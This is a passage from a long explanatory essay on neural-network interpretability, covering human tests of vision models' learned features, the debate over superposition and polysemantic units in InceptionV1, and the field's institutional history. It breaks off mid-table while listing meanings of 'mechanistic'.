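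The researchers tested features instead of single units. Sparse autoencoders had extracted these features from each network's final activations. The researchers took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet classes and chose the three features that contributed most to each network's classification of it. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per network. For every feature, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and a RISE heatmap of each photograph.

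In the localisation task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. The score depends on the value of the RISE heatmap at that point. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and p_μ the share below the heatmap's average value. Then

score = 0.5 × p/p_μ if p is below p_μ, and 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ) otherwise.

If 70% of a heatmap's pixels are darker than average, a click on a pixel brighter than 94% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.3 = 0.9. A click on an average pixel scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance. Random clicks would average 0.4 on this heatmap, and less on one where the brightness is more concentrated. This should lower the scores of networks with concentrated features, but they still scored best.

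In the other task, participants described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used CLIP to score how well the descriptions matched the pictures, and they also scored how well the descriptions agreed with each other.

About 440 people took part across the two tasks, and the analysis covers roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks. These are the median scores for localisation, match and agreement, and the average confidence:

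| Network | Localisation (chance 50) | Match with pictures (chance 0.19) | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

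All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised network of the same size, on localisation, match and agreement. ViT-B also had a higher match score than all four when CLIP was replaced with each of six other models for comparing pictures with text, so the match result doesn't depend on using CLIP.

The localisation result is less robust, because it relies on RISE heatmaps to define the right answer. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with another heatmap method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and the smaller supervised network fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed at the bottom. People may also have scored above chance by clicking on the main object without understanding the feature, much as the simple rules did in the 2021 study.

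Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding, since they were most confident about DINOv2, the network with the lowest localisation score. This is a problem for studies that only ask people whether a feature makes sense, because people may think they understand a feature when they don't. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for example, 16 students looked at features and single units and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each was interpretable.

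### Why the foundation models scored lower

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between a network's interpretability scores and its performance at classifying pictures, dividing them into regions, or telling which regions belong to the same object. They concluded that interpretability is independent of capability. But they tested only six networks, which is too few to establish this, because a correlation in a sample that small must exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant. The correlations with classifying pictures and dividing them into regions were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, which is compatible with a real tendency for more capable networks to be harder to interpret. The automated score had suggested the same tendency for 835 networks.

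The best predictor was how concentrated a network's features were within the picture, which had a correlation of 0.91 with localisation and 0.99 with the match score. This makes sense because a feature active only on an animal's ear is easier to point to than one weakly active over half the picture. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored nearly nine points higher than DINOv2 on localisation. The two models also differ in other ways, so this is only a promising hint that encouraging local features helps.

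Networks also tended to score higher if they grouped objects into broad categories as people do, although this was significant on only one of the two data sets used to measure it. Agreement with people about finer distinctions, such as between species of butterfly, made no significant difference. With so few networks, these properties may vary together, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the properties' effects. Five of the six networks were also about the same size, so the gap between supervised networks and foundation models might differ for larger networks.

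The study can't show how much the synthetic images contributed, because participants always saw them with photographs and heatmaps. Its scores also don't apply directly to single units, because they describe features from a sparse autoencoder, which only approximates a network's activations. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on each network from a different random start, 50% to 84% of the original features had a close match in the new set. Restricting the analysis to these features changed each network's localisation score by at most 3.3 points.

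## Were the mixed units a fact about networks or about the tools?

Colin and colleagues tested learned features because many researchers had stopped trusting single units. Too many units, especially in later layers, seemed to be *polysemantic*, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. Two examples from InceptionV1 did the most to convince the field that such units were normal. In October 2026, one of the researchers who had published those examples argued that he and his colleagues had misread both.

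### Cats' faces and the fronts of cars

The first example is unit 55 in mixed4e, one of InceptionV1's later layers, written as 4e:55. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* presented several different synthetic images for the unit, some showing cats and others showing cars. Three years later, in *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues described it as responding to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. They considered and rejected the possibility that these shared something subtle, because the synthetic images contained eyes, whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

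A unit like this makes a network's weights hard to interpret. Suppose 4e:55 had a weight of 2 to both the "tabby cat" score and the "sports car" score. An activation of 5 would add 10 to each score, and nobody could say what either weight means without knowing what was in the picture. Olah and colleagues called polysemantic units a major challenge for their programme.

### A car detector that fed into dog detectors

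The second example is a circuit. A unit in an earlier layer, mixed4c, detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer seemed to have no pure car detector. Instead, the car unit fed into several units that appeared to be mainly dog detectors.

Olah and colleagues inferred that the network had a clean car feature and then mixed it with others to save units. They named this *superposition*. An invented example with three dog units shows how a later layer could still recover the car:

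| Picture | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | A + B − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| One kind of dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Another kind of dog | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three units respond to dogs, and two also respond to cars, but a later unit that computes A + B − C responds only to cars. The circuit counts as a storage scheme only if some later unit computes a combination like this. This example also doesn't save any units yet, because it has three patterns and three units.

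### Three features in two units

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed where the saving could come from in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The activations of a layer with two units are points on a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions. A network can still store three features there by giving them directions 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

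The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of whichever features are present. The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and applying a ReLU. If only feature 1 is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU changes the negative values to 0, which leaves the correct values for the three features: 1, 0 and 0.

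| Features present | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two features present, each reading is half what it should be, and with all three present the readings fall to zero. This matters less when the features are rare. If each one independently appears in 5% of pictures, about 5% of the pictures that contain any of them contain more than one. If each appears in half of all pictures, the figure is 57%. The small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained overlapped rare features, but when features were common, they kept the most important ones and dropped the rest.

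Taken separately, the first unit's output changes with all three features, and the second unit's output rises with feature 2 and falls with feature 3. So superposition produces polysemantic units, but they can also arise without it. For example, rotating a two-unit layer by 45 degrees mixes its units without adding any features. The cat-and-car unit alone was therefore weak evidence for superposition. The car circuit seemed to be much stronger evidence, because a clean feature in one layer appeared to spread over unrelated units in the next.

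### Searching for features instead of units

If a layer holds more features than units, researchers have to look for directions. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had grouped the channels that were active together, but only within one photograph. In 2022 Thomas Fel and colleagues extended this to a whole class with a method called CRAFT. They cut photographs of the class into smaller crops, recorded each crop's activations as one row of a table A, and approximated it by two smaller tables without negative numbers:

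A ≈ UW.

Each row of W is a concept, meaning a fixed combination of channels, and U lists how strongly each crop shows each concept. CRAFT then varies the amount of each concept and measures how much the class score changes.

In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". CRAFT traced this mainly to two concepts, dirt and the ski trousers people wear to clear snow. A heatmap could have marked the astronaut's legs, but not shown that the network associated them with ski trousers. Fel and colleagues also tested whether CRAFT helped people predict a classifier's answers, and found a significant improvement in two of three scenarios.

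CRAFT finds a few concepts for one class at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to list everything that a layer represents. It turns a layer's activations a into a much longer list z and then rebuilds the activations from it:

z = ReLU(W_e a + b_e), â = W_d z + b_d.

Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ z_i.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second keeps most entries of z at zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one learned feature. Together these directions form the autoencoder's *dictionary*.

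In the two-unit layer above, a dictionary with the directions v₁, v₂ and v₃ can rebuild the activations (−0.5, 0.87) from a single entry, z₂ = 1. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 = 0.1. Setting z₂ to 0.95 lowers the loss slightly, to 0.0025 + 0.095 = 0.0975, so the penalty makes the autoencoder set every feature slightly too low. Many later versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest entries.

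Anthropic popularised the method in 2023 by applying it to a small language model, and Liv Gorton used it the following year to find InceptionV1's missing curve detectors. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic units into features that were easier to describe. But the extra curve detectors are weak evidence that the network combines unrelated features in the same units, since curves at neighbouring angles are closely related.

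Also in 2024, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues compared units with learned features directly in *Local vs Distributed Representations*. Across three experiments with 560 participants, people found the learned features easier to interpret, and the advantage was largest in the deepest layers. The features also contributed more to the network's decisions than single units did. This is good evidence that the learned features were more useful to people than the units of the network tested, but it doesn't show why those units were hard to interpret. Superposition is only one possible reason.

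### Different runs, different dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder can produce a different dictionary each time someone trains it, as Colin and colleagues found when they retrained theirs in 2026.

Suppose a layer represents the angle of a curve as a point on a circle, and the dictionary has ten entries to cover it. One training run might place them at 0, 36, 72 degrees and so on, and another at 18, 54, 90. Both sets reconstruct the activations equally well. But the network represents the angle continuously, so neither set corresponds to a list of separate curve features in the network.

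In 2025 Fel and colleagues reported in *Archetypal SAE* that even small changes to the training data could produce sharply different dictionaries. They limited the choice by requiring every direction d_i to be a weighted average of real activations a_j:

d_i = Σ_j w_ij a_j, with every w_ij ≥ 0 and Σ_j w_ij = 1.

This rules out directions that lie far from anything the network produces. The dictionaries became much more stable, and a version that allowed small departures from the rule rebuilt activations about as well as the best ordinary autoencoders. But a stable dictionary isn't necessarily correct, because a rule can also make every run settle on the same arbitrary division.

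Later that year, Fel and another group of colleagues used this kind of autoencoder to build a dictionary of 32,000 features for DINOv2, the vision transformer trained without labels. Some features that helped with classification were active everywhere in the picture *except* on the object, which people might not have guessed from the photographs that activated those features most. Features that helped divide a picture into regions mostly detected boundaries.

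But the dictionary did not fit the simplest picture of superposition, in which a network packs in as many independent features as possible, with their directions as close to perpendicular as they can get. The DINOv2 directions were more alike than that. Fel and colleagues suggested that the network's activations might be blends of a few typical examples instead of sums of nearly independent features.

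### Cammarata's new reading

Nick Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the premise of this work. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and that researchers can study a network's own units without first training a second network to untangle them.

In his new account, 4e:55 detects a V shape. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report by Gao (高, 2026) for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, lists other things that activate it, including foxes' pointed faces, flames and the spreading jets of water from fireboats. Round faces, balls and wheels push its value down. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so later layers can't use this unit to tell a wheel from a blank wall, but the negative examples help researchers work out what its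 weights compare.

The foxes and fireboats are useful evidence because "V shape" gives a reason to expect them, while "cats and cars" does not. The original reading relied heavily on synthetic images, which later proved a weaker guide than photographs in the Tübingen experiments. But Cammarata's group used synthetic images too. According to Gao, they adjusted the regulariser so that the search followed the activations that real photographs produce. This stronger prior makes pictures clearer whether or not the unit is simple. A full account of the unit also has to explain the cats' legs that *Zoom In* listed.

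Cammarata similarly argues that the dog units in the car circuit respond to things that face the camera and look symmetrical, whether dogs or cars, rather than to dogs specifically. The car signal passes through them because the car faces forwards, and then goes on to later car units.

On this account, the synthetic images showed dogs because many of the training photographs did. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so InceptionV1 has many units for parts of dogs. A search that starts from noise is likely to come across one of these units and make the image more dog-like at every step, since a dog's face is an easy way to produce a symmetrical, forward-facing shape. DeepDream's pictures had filled up with dogs in the same way.

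Cammarata's strongest point is that nothing in InceptionV1 uses the combination that was supposed to encode the car. The scheme in the table of dog units above works only if a later unit computes something like A + B − C. He adds that he and Olah never found another example and that he knows of none in the literature. Even people who doubt the new reading of the dog units have reason to stop treating the circuit as proof of superposition.

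### What the retrained networks show

Those two cases are new interpretations of a network that researchers had studied for years. Cammarata also trained new networks, which test whether mixed units can be avoided.

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost none of the units in its last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that in a redesigned network of the same size, trained on the same photographs, the share is 99–100%. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) identifies the new design as ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with *residual connections*, which add each layer's output to its input. InceptionV1 has no such connections, so any information a later layer uses has to pass through the units of every layer in between. This may be why its late layers "overflow", as Cammarata puts it.

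The result suggests that the amount of training data and the size of the network don't by themselves force units to be unreadable. It can't show what InceptionV1's own units were doing. It also leaves superposition some room, for two reasons:

- The two networks have a similar number of weights, but superposition depends on the number of units. ConvNeXt's layers typically widen the list of activations fourfold before narrowing it again, which gives features more space.
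- Features might overlap in the running total that the residual connections carry, and not in the units. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this division in language models, because the running total has a greater need for compression and overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. If ConvNeXt works similarly, the redesign moved the superposition without removing it.

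The 99–100% figure is also hard to reconcile with the tests by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in which ConvNeXt did slightly worse than InceptionV1. Gao reports that Cammarata believes better networks are easier to interpret, but the automated scores for 835 networks suggested the opposite. The studies measured different things. Zimmermann's group tested units from the whole network by asking people to match photographs, whereas Cammarata's figure covers one layer and depends on judging whether a unit has a clear meaning. People can be confident in such judgements and still be wrong, as their descriptions of DINOv2's features had shown.

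Cammarata also tested whether a shortage of units causes superposition. He reduced InceptionV1's layer mixed3b, the one with the ten curve detectors, from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If a shortage were the cause, these ten units should have been heavily mixed, but they were all easy to interpret and covered a broader range of features. One responded to curves and rings, replacing the ten separate curve detectors, and two responded to various round shapes.

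This is a weaker test of superposition than it looks, because the theory predicts overlap only for rare features. In the original network, the best-studied curve detector was active in 11% of cases. If the other units were about as active, roughly 0.11 × 480 ≈ 53 of them would be active at once, and ten units could not keep 53 simultaneous signals apart. Overlap would then gain the network little, and merging related features makes more sense. Compressing a late layer would be more informative, because features there, such as particular objects, are much rarer.

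Cammarata trained versions of the redesigned network that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller ones had units for broad categories, such as cars in general, and the larger ones had separate units for particular kinds of car. He also retrained the original InceptionV1 design. Its deep layers were still messy, so he doesn't claim that better tools make every unit in such a network neat. But when he followed the least readable units, he found them spreading to related concepts.

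### A rival explanation for mixed units

Cammarata calls this spreading *recursive generalisation*. A unit starts by responding to one thing and extends to related things during training. In an example that Gao retells, a unit first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers. It extends to other yellow things and other round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli would call the unit polysemantic, although each step made sense.

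The danger is that a long enough chain can connect anything to anything. If dogs in flower fields are a legitimate link between rapeseed and broccoli, a determined researcher could probably link cats to cars without any V shapes. Leavitt and Morcos's demand for claims that could turn out false applies here. Fortunately, the two explanations do make different predictions:

| Experiment | If unrelated features share units to save space | If units generalise step by step |
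|---|---|---|
| Retrain the network from new random weights | Different features share a unit each time, since many pairings are about equally good | Features that share a unit are related every time |
| Record a unit throughout training | An unrelated feature can appear without intermediate steps | Each new response grows out of an earlier one |
| Show 4e:55 V shapes that are neither cats nor cars | Little response | Strong response |
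| Examine later layers | Some units compute the combination that recovers a hidden feature | Later units use what the inputs have in common, such as facing the camera |
| Reduce the number of units | Rare, unrelated features share units | Units cover broader categories |

Both processes could occur in the same network, so a clear result for one unit would not settle the matter for all of them.

### Critics and evidence from language models

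Most of the public argument has been about language models, which take up much of Cammarata's essay. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, his project at OpenAI explained only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model. DeepTech cautions that the two figures aren't comparable, because the models, tools and standards all changed, and adds that superposition has independent theoretical and experimental support, which the essay does not overturn.

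Three well-known researchers were sceptical of the essay, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises coverage by *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field.

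Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because knowing what a unit responds to is a small part of knowing how thousands of units produce an answer, as the curve detectors had shown. None of the three objections, as reported, concerns the V shape or the dog units. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

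In November, Goodfire published more detailed results in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations examined, chosen separately for each input, raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

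A model isn't necessarily easy to follow just because only a small share of its neurons matter. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 language models. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This is an objection to the word "clean" more than to the claim that single neurons have describable jobs.

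Researchers at Anthropic have taken both positions within a few months. In August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still took polysemantic neurons and superposition as the starting point in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. In November, Shone and Dunlap measured what each neuron adds to a language model's output, whereas earlier work had mostly looked at what activates it. A neuron that served two overlapping features should often add something irrelevant along with what is needed, but Shone and Dunlap found neurons adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

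One of their neurons is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. In both cases it adds the word "John", although judged by its inputs alone it looks as mixed as the cat-and-car unit.

Cammarata's group has also used a test that would suit the vision examples well. One AI agent writes a description of a neuron, and a second agent, which has no access to the neuron, uses the description to write new texts that should activate it and similar ones that should not. DeepTech reports that in a trial with 200 random neurons, among the cases that could be scored, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, against 11% of the others. A similar test for 4e:55 would give someone only the words "V shape" and ask for drawings. The counterexamples would be photographs of cats with round faces, which should activate the unit under the old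 description but not under the new one.

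## Who did this work, and how did their settings shape it?

Hilton and Cammarata gave such different figures because they had different standards for what counts as understanding a network. Research groups had disagreed about those standards since the first heatmaps, and most judged explanations by tests that their own field already used.

### What each group counted as a good explanation

In the early 2010s, computer vision researchers compared their methods in contests, so groups at Oxford, MIT and Georgia Tech scored their heatmaps by how well they located objects. The score let referees compare each new method with the previous one. Programs that locate objects normally learn from boxes drawn by hand, so a classifier that could locate them after training on labels alone would also save work. A method could therefore be valuable even if its heatmaps didn't accurately show what the classifier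 relied on.

The Berlin researchers wanted to know how much each input raised or lowered the score. Klaus-Robert Müller of the Technical University co-wrote both the 2009 paper on explanation vectors and the 2015 paper on relevance propagation. His groups often worked on problems from chemistry and medicine, and Frederick Klauschen, who also co-wrote the 2015 paper, was a pathologist. A chemist wants to know which molecular fragments make a compound dangerous and which make it safer. A method can show this by giving each input a positive or negative share of the score, but not by drawing a box around an object.

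Researchers at Google judged interpretability work by different standards. Been Kim helped create SmoothGrad and TCAV there, and also co-wrote the sanity checks and the remove-and-retrain benchmark, in which ordinary SmoothGrad did badly. Dumitru Erhan, who had introduced activation maximisation in Montreal nine years earlier, also co-wrote the benchmark. Meanwhile Olah and his collaborators, at Google and later OpenAI, studied one network closely and published their observations. *Zoom In* compared their work to early cell biology, when researchers learned a great deal by describing what they saw through a microscope.

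The groups in Tübingen, Brown University and Toulouse worked more like experimental psychologists. The Tübingen group studied explanations by having people choose between two pictures, a standard task in perception research. Thomas Serre of Brown, who also worked with an AI institute in Toulouse, co-wrote the study of whether heatmaps help people predict a classifier's answers. He also co-wrote CRAFT and MACO, so his group both invented explanation methods and tested them on people.

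A poor explanation could pass each group's test:

| Groups | What made an explanation good | How a poor one could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, MIT, Georgia Tech | The heatmap fell on the object | It marked the object although the network relied on the background |
| Berlin | The inputs' shares added up to the score | It divided the score in an arbitrary way |
| Olah and his collaborators | Pictures and other evidence about a unit agreed | The pictures looked clear but covered only the unit's strongest responses |
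| Tübingen, Brown, Toulouse | People could predict what the network would do | People could rule out the wrong answer without understanding the unit |

### A journal for interactive articles

Olah's group published most of its vision work in Distill, an online journal that Olah and his Google colleague Shan Carter launched on 20 March 2017 with support from OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research. Carter and Olah (2017) complained in *Distill: Supporting Clarity in Machine Learning* that interactive diagrams often didn't count as real academic contributions because no research journal could publish them. Olah gave up writing most of his articles for his blog, where they had been read more than two million times, to edit the journal. Michael Nielsen (2017), a member of the steering committee, hoped readers would be able to change a model, test a hypothesis and immediately see the result.

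Authors submitted each article to the journal Distill as a web page, with its code, on the software-sharing site GitHub. Editors and outside reviewers commented there, and Distill made the reviews public when it published the article. Readers could raise further objections after publication, and the journal could display a serious one in the margin if the author didn't address it. Reviewers judged the quality of the explanation as well as the science. In its guide, Distill warned authors that writing and illustrating an article often took more than 100 hours.

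In August 2018 Distill's editors reported in *Distill Update 2018* that the journal had published only 12 papers, but that these had attracted over a million readers and an average of 23 citations each. That average would have put Distill among the top 2% of academic journals, although the editors admitted that the comparison was unfair to journals that publish far more. Some articles came with notebooks that let readers rerun experiments in the browser. More than 6,000 people had opened one, about 3% of those who had viewed those articles.

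Distill's format suited research whose results were thousands of pictures. A printed paper could show a few dozen synthetic images, whereas a Distill article could let readers browse every channel in a layer and judge whether the authors had picked unusually clear examples. But browsing can't show whether an image helps people predict what a unit does. The Tübingen group later measured this.

The journal also had a conflict of interest that was hard to avoid. Few people had both the scientific and the design skills it needed, so its editors wrote a sizeable share of its articles. An independent editor handled each of these, but critics still accused the journal of promoting its own staff. As a result, the editors held back several of their own articles that they thought readers would have valued.

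On 2 July 2021 they announced a one-year break, which became indefinite. *Distill Hiatus* (2021), by Olah, Cammarata and two other editors, gives several reasons:

- **Workload:** The editors were volunteers, and they had often spent 50 hours or more improving a single early article. Several of them burned out.
- **Conflicting roles:** An editor who had spent weeks helping an author then had to decide whether to reject the article.
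- **Doubts about the purpose:** The editors no longer believed that a journal would win academic recognition for unusual work. Open-minded institutions already accepted it wherever it appeared, and conservative ones hadn't changed their minds.

They had also concluded that the main obstacle for authors was the effort and skill such articles required, not the lack of a place to publish them. They recommended that people publish on their own websites instead.

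### What the US military paid for

Some research groups had a sponsor with its own idea of a good explanation. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), say it was meant for people who have to act on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether an automatic alert deserves attention.

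Eleven teams developed explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Charles River Analytics, a company that led one team, announced a contract worth close to $8 million, and Oregon State University announced funding of $6.5 million. The psychology team included Shane Mueller, who was awarded $808,450 according to Michigan Tech's *Shane Mueller Awarded DARPA Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Grant* (2017). The team's work included *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of earlier research with a bibliography of about 60 pages.

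Two of the teams drew on methods for image classifiers. One, led by the company Raytheon BBN, included Georgia Tech and MIT. It combined Grad-CAM with units matched to concepts, and its system was meant to give explanations such as "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". The other, led by the University of California, Berkeley, included Boston University, where Petsiuk and colleagues developed RISE.

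DARPA required more than a convincing heatmap. It planned to compare people who used a system with full, partial or no explanations, and to measure whether they could predict the system's behaviour, do their task better and tell when to trust it. Computer vision researchers had rarely tested their methods this strictly.

In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), Charles River's team found evidence that explanations can help people work with an AI system. People played a small game based on StarCraft II with an AI helper that was good in some situations and bad in others, so they benefited from knowing when to use it. With explanations, they understood the helper better and the pair played better. The team found no significant improvement without explanations. However, the study tested explanations of a game-playing program's actions, not heatmaps of photographs.

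### What European law requires

In 2016 the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, argued that the regulation would let people demand an explanation of algorithmic decisions about them. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

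Goodman and Flaxman thought an adequate explanation would at least have to show how the input features relate to the prediction, including which ones matter most. Attribution methods are meant to do something close to this, so the inventors of these methods had a legal argument for their work.

Lawyers disputed whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) points out that Article 22 mainly entitles people to have a human review the decision. The words "to obtain an explanation" appear only in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble and isn't binding by itself.

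An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her credit as too poor. In *Automated credit assessment* (February 2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled that such a person is entitled to an explanation of how the decision was reached. The company responsible must describe the procedure "actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result.

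The case didn't involve images, but the words "actually applied" come close to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. The court's suggestion resembles occlusion more than a gradient map, because it involves working out what would have happened with a different input.

### Synthetic images for living neurons

Neuroscientists had a more direct use for this research. Since Hubel and Wiesel's work on cats, they had looked for the pictures that excite a cell most, usually by showing an animal pictures chosen in advance. Activation maximisation offered a way to search without guessing. But nobody can compute a gradient through an animal's brain, and in 2019 three groups found ways round this.

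Carlos Ponce, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues at Harvard used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. They showed monkeys pictures made by an image generator while recording from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a region that responds to complex objects. The algorithm kept the generator's input codes for the pictures that made a neuron fire most, then mixed and altered those codes to produce the next set. The evolved pictures often made the neurons fire more than any of the natural photographs tested. Some resembled animals or people the monkeys knew, and others matched no category the researchers could name.

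Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo at MIT used a deep network to predict how sites in V4, an intermediate visual area in monkeys, respond to pictures. They ran activation maximisation on the network rather than on the brain itself, then showed the resulting images to the monkeys. On average, the images raised activity about 40% above the highest level that natural pictures had produced. The researchers also tried to excite one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, and partly succeeded.

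Edgar Walker, Fabian Sinz, Andreas Tolias and colleagues did something similar in mice, in a collaboration between Texas and Tübingen. They trained a network on the responses of neurons in the primary visual cortex, used it to synthesise the image that should excite each neuron most, and showed the images to the same mice. Many of the images contained corners, checkerboards or curves, whereas textbooks describe cells in this region as detectors of edges and stripes. The synthesised images excited the neurons more than striped patterns fitted to the same cells did.

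The MIT and mouse experiments tested the models as well as the synthetic images. If an image designed on a model excites the real neuron, the model has correctly predicted the response to a picture quite unlike the ones used to build it. But doubts about interpreting such images remain, because an image that pushes a neuron 40% beyond its natural maximum shows the neuron in an unusual state. Geirhos and colleagues raised the same objection to synthetic images for artificial units.

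### The move to language models

In 2021, several of the researchers who had studied InceptionV1's circuits turned to language models at Anthropic, a new AI company that Olah had co-founded. They published their results as a series of web articles, much as Distill's editors had recommended. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) tells the history of this move from the point of view of researchers who were already studying language models.

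After the group moved, it kept looking for features and circuits, the main ideas in *Zoom In*. One early discovery was the *induction head*, an attention head that helps a language model continue a repeated pattern. Given the text "ABABA", it attends to a B that followed an earlier A, which makes the model more likely to predict B next. It depends on another head in an earlier layer, so the researchers had to explain how components work together, as they had with curve detectors.

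Superposition and sparse autoencoders became even more important than they had been for images. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) present both as standard parts of the field. They also call universality, the idea that similar networks form similar circuits, a fundamental premise, because without it researchers would have to start again with every model. That is a reason to hope universality is true, but not evidence for it. *Zoom In* had been more cautious about the same claim.

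Feature visualisation didn't transfer well to language models. Gradient ascent doesn't work on text the same way it does on images, because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't slightly change the word "cat". Researchers who study language models mostly label a unit by reading the texts that activate it most, much as others had looked at the photographs that most activated a unit in an image classifier.

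### Two communities, one name

Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from heatmaps, which researchers increasingly distrusted by 2020. At the time, most interpretability work involved heatmaps, and most machine learning research was about vision. Saphra found that more than three times as many papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the leading conferences on language.

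Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, compare heatmaps to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained actions through stimuli and responses without reference to thoughts. They compare mechanistic work to the cognitive psychology that replaced it. The comparison fits LIME and RISE, which examine only a network's inputs and outputs. It fits class activation maps less well, because they are built from a network's internal activations, as Davies and Khakzar acknowledge. They see explanations of behaviour and of mechanism as complementary.

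The original contrast was with the heatmaps of explainable AI. The open dispute that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe came later and was with researchers in natural language processing (NLP). They had been studying the insides of language models since about 2016 and had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. They had already tried to link single neurons to concepts, and had debated whether finding information in a network shows that the network uses it. Circuit analysis was new in computer vision but continued existing work in NLP.

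Many newcomers to the field came because they feared that advanced AI could endanger humanity, and until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on forums and blogs. When they began to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing old methods and ignoring about five years of earlier papers. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports both this complaint and the newcomers' reply that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight.

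Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current meanings of "mechanistic":

| Meaning | What it covers | Example from vision research |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causes inside the network | Removing a unit and measuring the effect |
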